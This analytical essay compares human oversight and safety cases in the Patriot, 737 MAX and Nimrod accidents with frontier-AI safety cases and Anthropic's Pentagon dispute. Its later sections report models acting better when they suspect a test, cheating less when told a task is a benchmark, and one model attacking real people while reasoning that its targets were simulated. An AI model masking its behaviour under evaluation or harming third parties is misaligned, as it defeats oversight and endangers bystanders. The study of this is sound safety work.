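Both the Army's trainers and the crews seem to have understood "trust" as an instruction to act on the computer's classification. The decision to fire rested partly on that instruction. Defining trust more carefully would have helped only if someone had also told the crews where the computer tended to go wrong and given them a way to check.

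"Reliable" was used less consistently. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the Patriot battalions "operated reliably" and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Hawley concludes that the total system, meaning the hardware and crew together, was not reliable enough at classifying and identifying targets. Both statements can be true. The Board was writing after the war, so its use of the word cannot have affected the shootings.

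The apparent error rate also depends on the denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two aircraft, so more than 99.99 percent of sorties avoided that outcome, although many never came near a Patriot. But Patriots fired at only 11 targets, and two of those, or 18 percent, were friendly. The Tornado was the only one of the 11 engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so that label was wrong the only time a crew acted on it.

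The Board's summary considers how the system was operated as well as its success rate. It criticises a largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software, as a poor match for a war with roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It accepts that heavy missile attacks would need such a design. The Army had a reason for its training, since a crew that hesitates under a real attack may die, but that reason applied to a war with heavy missile attacks rather than to this one.

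### An order to get ready

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the shootdown partly to the system's automatic mode, in which the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise it to fire.

Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower, among ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded it, the guidance for crews was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles left too little time to engage them any other way, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after using it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.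 Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper and argued for caution, without success.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that there would be a second check before anything was fired. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile where the track had been, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

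If this account is right, the officer used "ready" to mean "prepare", but the order had the same effect as "fire". Separate commands for the two would very probably have prevented that launch, or at least made the officer's choice explicit. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so a display showing the mode might have worked just as well.

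Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. It found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the command centre ordered the launch, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made the others more confident. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce false missile tracks when following the same aircraft. In that case, agreement between two batteries was weak evidence, because the same interference could mislead both.

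### Other explanations for the shootings

There is a strong case that faulty identification equipment was the main cause of the Tornado's loss. The British board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, however trusting the crew were. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. But the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the loss had no single cause.

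The equipment failure was predictable, so it does not excuse the flaws in the rest of the argument. The Defense Science Board says that poor IFF performance had shown up in many training exercises, and is puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The operator is most needed when a transponder fails, and if that happens often, somebody should have tested what operators do in those cases.

*Machine Failing* puts most of the blame on the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors fix the design early, and by the time operators try it, changes are too expensive. According to the study, more experienced crews would probably not have helped much, because they would still have had little time or information. The British inquiry gives the crew that fired on the Tornado about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 paper puts the decision at less than ten seconds. A minute might have been enough to ask the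 neighbouring battery what it could see, but in ten seconds the crew could do little except accept or reject the computer's label.

The study also describes an earlier Patriot failure with the same kind of gap. In 1991 the system let a Scud through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

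The Army later gave crews more oversight of firing decisions and taught them to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of upgraded software, and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. On that view, a rule requiring human control does little if anyone sitting at the console satisfies it.

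### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during development that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

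The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains how the original version worked:

1. While the pilot flew by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS monitored the angle of attack, using one sensor at a time.
2. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
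4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot used the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

When the sensor worked, its reading fell as the nose came down, and MCAS returned the stabiliser to its previous position. On three flights in 2018 and 2019, the sensor was stuck at a high reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down after each correction by the pilots.

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
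|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered MCAS several times, then switched off the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered MCAS more than 20 times, but not fully at the end | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Countered MCAS, switched off the motor, then apparently switched it back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

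### How an assumption about pilots set the hazard class

Boeing rated the unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload but would not destroy the aircraft. This rating depended on the pilots and was fair if they always responded as Boeing assumed, by readily recognising the stabiliser's movement, countering it without exceptional skill or strength, and following the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the motor.

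Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings, so the test measured how pilots respond to an easier problem.

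Boeing then had to show that each system supporting MCAS met the standard for a major hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) fail-safe principle does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out depending on one sensor at a time. The major rating, which rested on the assumption that pilots would cope with a bad sensor, allowed that design.

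Some arithmetic shows how much the argument was asking of the pilots. Suppose MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours, roughly the limit for a major hazard, and one crew in 100 failed to recover:

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

That would be 100 times the usual limit for catastrophic failures, which is one per billion hours. To stay within the limit, crews would have to recover from at least 9,999 of every 10,000 failures. By the 3/*T* rule, testers would need to see crews recover from about 30,000 simulated failures in a row to support that claim.

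### What the reviews found

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included making Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, developing validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and requiring cockpit tools that show crews which action matters most. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported that nobody had a method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

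Boeing made the same assumptions for the MAX as for all its other models. They were consistent with FAA guidance, which said that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the accident crews had not acted as this assumption required.

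The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not recognise a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they corrected it and started again five seconds later. The phrase "immediate action" does not specify which action, how soon, or with how many alarms sounding. A simulator test could much more easily have shown pilots failing a requirement that specified these things.

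Boeing and the FAA both used "major" as the name of a hazard class, and the requirements for MCAS depended on that classification. The mistake was in the evidence for putting MCAS in that class. The word seems to have caused little confusion, so agreeing on its definition again would have changed nothing.

Better oversight might have caught the mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing changed MCAS during development from a relatively benign function to a much more aggressive one, without properly updating the safety documents. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, knew too little about MCAS to judge that work independently, and had very few human-factors experts. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA staff assessing pilot training did not fully understand the function either.

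Commercial pressure probably mattered as well. The review reports signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Better definitions don't protect a regulator from deception, but an honest company under no pressure could have followed the same guidance, run the same simulator test and reached the same hazard class, so the assumption was dangerous by itself.

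Telling pilots about the hazard was not enough either. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision describing the effects of a faulty sensor, with instructions to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Four months later the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. They apparently restored power to the motor shortly before the crash.

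### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) lists the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises, and leaves pilots able to overcome it by pulling on the column. The safety argument therefore depends less on pilots diagnosing the problem quickly.

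Congress changed the certification law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also required new airliner types to have alerting systems that help crews decide what to do first. Congress later exempted designs already awaiting approval from the alerting requirement, including two more versions of the MAX, but required further safety improvements to the MAX in return.

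In 2024 the FAA issued a rule that made safety assessments more consistent across an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. The rule mainly addresses how equipment failures occur and combine. It does not by itself provide the validated methods the NTSB asked for to predict pilots' responses.

### When one fault disables both safeguards

The Patriot crews trusted their system more than it deserved, and training in calibrated trust might have helped them. The Lion Air pilots could hardly trust or distrust MCAS, because their manual did not mention it. The MAX needed better evidence about pilots before anyone chose the hazard class for MCAS. The Patriot needed such evidence about its operators too, since nobody had tested whether they could catch the computer's mistakes.

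In both cases the person was meant to be a safeguard, but the fault they were needed to catch also made it harder for them to respond correctly. The Tornado's silent transponder misled both the computer and the crew. The MAX's faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off many cockpit alerts. So the machine and the person did not meet the chemical plant calculation's requirement that safeguards fail independently.

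The imagined drone has the same problem if a crew member checks each label before anyone fires. As before, 70 percent of the labels come in clear air, where 5 percent are wrong, and 30 percent come in haze, where 45 percent are wrong. Suppose the crew member catches 95 percent of wrong labels in clear air but only 50 percent in haze, because haze makes the picture harder for people to read as well. An engineer who used overall averages would multiply a 17 percent error rate by an 18.5 percent chance of missing an error, and expect about 31 wrong labels in every 1,000 to get past both. Working it out separately for each condition gives more than twice as many:

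1,000 × (0.7 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 69

The manufacturer can and should still test the classifier without a crew. But how many wrong labels go uncorrected also depends on the crew, so the evidence for any claim about that number has to include results from real operators looking at hazy pictures with the wrong label already on the screen.

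## Safety cases from aircraft to frontier AI

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers use it to combine evidence about a machine with evidence about its crew. Tate recommends such arguments in place of general talk about trust. Britain's nuclear and military aviation regulators expect safety cases, and AI companies have begun to publish something similar. People disagree about whether a safety case gives readers good grounds for confidence or only appears to. The main evidence for doubt is an RAF aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan 18 months after its safety case was finished.

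### The parts of a safety case

A safety case for the imaginary chemical plant might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | One reactor, using its present catalyst, with trained operators on every shift |
| Claim | The plant will release toxic gas no more than once every 20,000 years |
| Argument | A release needs the cooling, the operators and the automatic shutdown all to fail, and they fail independently |
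| Evidence | Records of past cooling failures, results of operator drills, and 600 shutdown tests without a failure |

Suppose a visiting engineer reads this and finds that the alarm and the shutdown use the same thermometer, which reads too low in one of every 100 cooling failures. Neither safeguard would act in those cases, so the plant could expect a release at least every 1,000 years:

1/10 per year × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

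That is 20 times the claimed rate, even though every item of evidence is accurate. The mistake is in the argument, and the visitor could find it because somebody had written down the assumption of independence. Exposing such mistakes is the best reason for writing safety cases, but it works only if a reader looks for them.

### The Nimrod

XV230, a Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft, was the first of its type to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over southern Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and there was no automatic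 system to put it out.

The danger was decades old and came from three design flaws, which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises. The original aircraft had a hot-air duct close to fuel pipes, a modification in about 1979 added more hot ducting, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, fitted in 1989, created another way for fuel to escape.

A safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

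Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open", so nobody had shown that they were under control, and 30 percent "Unclassified", so they had no risk rating. The fire hazard around the hot duct was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

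The project team put a relatively junior person in charge, signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the whole process had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and have little reason to ask whether it could cause a fire.

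The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. In a speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK conference, Haddon-Cave described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed no one because people had got used to them. By the early 2000s the aircraft were also older, harder to maintain and flying heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so a record from younger aircraft on easier missions did not show that they were safe.

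Cost cutting and staffing problems also contributed to the loss. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft had a target of cutting its costs by 20 percent in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* describes how financial targets displaced attention to airworthiness. A team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 had already warned of low staffing and declining experience, which a better template for the safety case would not have fixed. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so the poor argument in the actual safety case was a cause of the loss as well as a result of these pressures.

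Vocabulary was a small part of the problem. The labels "Open" and "Unclassified" were clear warnings, and anyone who read the reports could have seen how often they appeared. The term "independent adviser" did more harm, because QinetiQ never clarified its role, and its presence at the meetings made the sign-off look better supported than it was. A written duty to read the reports and list the open hazards would probably have helped more than any definition of "safe".

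### What changed after the Nimrod

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He thought safety cases had become an end in themselves, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system instead of by outside contractors. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". An engineer writing a risk case has to look for risks instead of starting from the conclusion that the system is safe.

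The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010 to regulate military flying, and the MAA kept the term "safety case". *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual for air system safety cases, divides a case into five facets: context, management of hazards, compliance with regulations, an effective safety management system, and confidence in the case. It includes a checklist for the operating context and a chapter on pitfalls, drawn partly from the Nimrod. Treating confidence as a separate facet is an improvement because a team must show that its case is convincing as well as complete.

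The lessons of the Nimrod inquiry spread beyond aviation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which inspects Britain's nuclear sites, gives its inspectors a guide on safety cases with an appendix on the traps the inquiry identified. In nuclear power, the operator writes the safety case, and the regulator's inspectors, whose job is to challenge it, decide whether it is good enough.

### Looking for doubts

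Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the critical-systems specialists who addressed the AI Security Institute's conference in 2024, have a method for writing the hostile reader into the case. They call it Assurance 2.0. Its authors have to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. They record each one beside the claim it threatens, then do one of three things:

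1. Refute the doubt with further argument and evidence.
2. Change the system or weaken the claim until the doubt no longer applies.
3. Accept the doubt as a residual risk, and explain why it is too small to affect the decision.

In the chemical plant, "both safeguards might share a sensor" is a defeater for the claim that the safeguards are independent. The engineers could answer it by fitting a second thermometer, or keep the single one and claim one release every 1,000 years.

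Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite. A simple way to measure this is to divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

If the evidence is about equally likely with or without the hazard (a likelihood ratio near 1), it is nearly useless, however much of it there is. A Nimrod could easily fly for years without a fire whether or not it had a badly placed hot pipe, so the long record was poor evidence about that hazard.

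The method alone could not have saved XV230. BAE Systems' reports already listed the fire hazard as open, much like an unanswered defeater, and the customer still accepted the work. Recording doubts helps only if someone has the authority to refuse a case that leaves them unanswered, and uses that authority. The method also cannot reveal a doubt that nobody thinks of.

### Proposals for AI

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed that developers write safety cases before deploying advanced models. They described four kinds of argument:

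- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but safeguards such as monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe, but would behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe, and people have good reason to believe them.

"Trustworthiness" here is much narrower than Tate's term, because it concerns only the model's behaviour and leaves out how well people use it.

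Developers would be expected to rely on inability first and move to the other arguments as models improve. In 2024 the AI Security Institute and its collaborators wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. A developer using it lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to get its best performance. The argument fails once the model starts to pass these tasks. By September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released. A safety case for models like these has to depend more on control and trustworthiness, which are much harder to test.

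Marie Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), argued that developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases from their existing safety policies. They thought safety cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs, because it is hard to understand how the models work and people use them for many different things. They also wanted research on when developers should update a case after deployment, which matters more for a model with new versions every few months than for an aircraft in service for decades.

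### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The company's fullest argument for such ratings is in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers earlier models, and the system card published with Mythos 5.2 updates its assessment.

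The August report is organised around eight claims and lists its limitations, so its form is close to that of a safety case. Six of the claims roughly match three of the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described.

| Kind of argument | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| Trustworthiness | Known misalignment should do little harm; severe misalignment that is hidden and pervasive is very unlikely; hidden misalignment that depends on the situation should do little harm |
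| Control | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic's claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic says only that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if the pieces are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds and each independent line cuts the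 odds of misalignment to a third of their previous value. Four independent lines would reduce the probability to about 1 percent (odds of 1 to 81). If two of the lines add nothing to the other two, the probability would be 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9).

Tests of new models and experience with earlier ones could well share a weakness, because both depend partly on how models behave when people are testing them.

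Unlike the Nimrod's safety case, Anthropic's has changed in response to bad news. In April Anthropic rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model as "very low", though higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A company that only wanted to appear safe would have had little reason to raise the rating.

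### When the model suspects a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute reports that it tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before release and that the model considered the possibility of being in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. A safe model always passes a certain test. A dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 percent of the time, but one that does recognise it behaves itself and passes 95 percent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is

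- unrecognised test: (0.1 × 0.20) / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent
- recognised test: (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5 percent

In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.05, so in the second case the testers learn almost nothing from the same test and result.

Running more tests would not help much. If a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects it is being evaluated in 96 percent of them, only 40 passes are unaffected by that suspicion. By the 3/*T* rule, 1,000 unaffected passes would rule out a failure rate above 0.3 percent, but 40 rule out only a rate above 7.5 percent, and even that assumes the 40 are typical.

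The 96 percent figure needs careful reading, however, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and neither need affect what it does. If Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious during ordinary work, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour there. How much the test evidence is weakened depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it thinks someone is testing it.

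Anthropic's own measure comes closer to this. Investigators reviewed transcripts of a model's tests using tools that read its internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43 percent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes, or even in which direction.

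An experiment by another LessWrong writer suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving the model a task designed to elicit cheating. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and the writer calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests that a model recognises as tests would understate its cheating almost fivefold.

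A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

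Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. When a model suspects a test, testers should discount its good behaviour much more than its bad behaviour, because the suspicion might be why it behaved well.

In August Anthropic had listed among its report's limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it believed. Bloomfield and Rushby would count that as a properly recorded defeater. It still needs an answer, and more tests that the model recognises as tests can't provide one.

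The rating of "low" could still be justified, because it depends on safeguards as well as tests. But those safeguards include monitoring, in which other AI systems review what a model does and the reasoning it writes down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. With less confidence in the tests, the argument has to rely more on monitoring, which is becoming more difficult.

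### Objections from safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly and don't say enough about which risks are tolerable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for AI safety, also aims to rebuild AI safety cases on methods from older safety-critical industries. It works through a case about a model that only appears to share its developers' aims and could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

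The plant's safety case covers one reactor and one catalyst, but a general-purpose model has no comparably narrow setting. Defenders can partly answer this objection by defining the setting, which Clymer and colleagues make their first step. Anthropic argues separately about use inside the company and use by customers. For internal use, it can at least describe what the model has access to and who is monitoring it. The objection still applies to customer use, which is partly why Khlaaf wants hazards assessed for each use.

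Thresholds are a harder problem. By themselves, "low" and "very low" are not rates, so nobody can compare them with one release every 20,000 years or work out how much riskier "low" is than "very low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a line. He asks what result would have triggered Anthropic's next threshold for biological weapons, and disputes its decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had updated both thresholds in August.

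One reason for flexibility is that nobody has the accident statistics to set a rate. Buhl and colleagues count flexibility as one of the main benefits of safety cases, since models, safeguards and people's understanding of them are all changing quickly. These are fair reasons for not having a precise number, but they don't explain why the developer should be the one to choose the threshold.

Critics also object to a company judging its own safety case. Companies normally write their own, as BAE Systems did and nuclear operators do, and they usually know the system best. But a nuclear operator then has to convince an inspector, whereas Anthropic wrote the case for Mythos 5.2, judged it good enough itself and released the model.

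Outsiders did contribute. METR (2026) evaluated the model's ability to do AI research before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text. It discloses all this at the top of the page, and has separately published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach the company's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It nevertheless judged this level of evaluation too shallow for more powerful models, and called for independent risk assessments.

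These reviewers have done much more than QinetiQ did. They have examined the models or the evidence, and they publish their disagreements. If METR or the AI Security Institute found a serious doubt that Anthropic had not answered, it could publish the doubt, but it has no power to withhold approval for a model's release.

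## Reliable systems and reliable suppliers

Anthropic judged its own safety case for Mythos 5.2. Earlier in 2026 it had tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its Claude models, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Both sides said they wanted something dependable, but Anthropic meant how a model behaves, while the Pentagon mostly meant whether it could keep using the model as it chose.

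These problems need different remedies. If the imagined drone's classifier mislabels vehicles in haze, the unit needs better training data or a rule against flying in haze. If the classifier works perfectly but its maker can withdraw it in the middle of a campaign, more testing won't help, and the unit needs a firmer contract, its own copy or a second supplier. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and integrity as the absence of improper alterations. The Pentagon's complaints were mainly about availability and integrity.

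### "Not reliable enough"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, Claude's developer, mostly from undisputed evidence. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used the model. With the limits in place, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

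That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

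In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought it incompatible with democratic values, and a more reliable model would not have changed that.

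Amodei's statement is incomplete as a claim about reliability in the engineering sense. He gave no error rate, time period or operating conditions, and did not say how good a model would have to be before Anthropic lifted the restriction. In emails to the Pentagon, he had based the judgement on Anthropic's training and testing of Claude and on how grave a mistake could be. A safety engineer would also weigh the chance of an error against its severity, but would have written down the threshold.

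The Pentagon does not seem to have argued that Claude was reliable enough. At the meeting, Hegseth answered that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold "veto power" over his department.

That answer has a good argument behind it. The Pentagon already has a process for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is ready, under Directive 3000.09, and a supplier's restriction adds a second approval by people who are not accountable to voters or commanders. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander would find it very hard to plan an operation that depended on such a call.

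However, the directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the reviews it requires. A promise to use a model only lawfully is therefore weaker than a promise to use it only after those reviews. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

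### From distrust to a supply-chain risk

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

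Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The Pentagon would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when it became hostile in the press.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) answers that the company cannot access, alter or disable Claude once it is running in the Pentagon's classified systems. The San Francisco court heard similar evidence that a deployed model does not change by itself and that the government tests every replacement before using it. The government did not contest this, but argued that Anthropic might build its own moral and policy judgements into a future model before delivering it, and that AI is too opaque for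 anyone to be sure of finding them.

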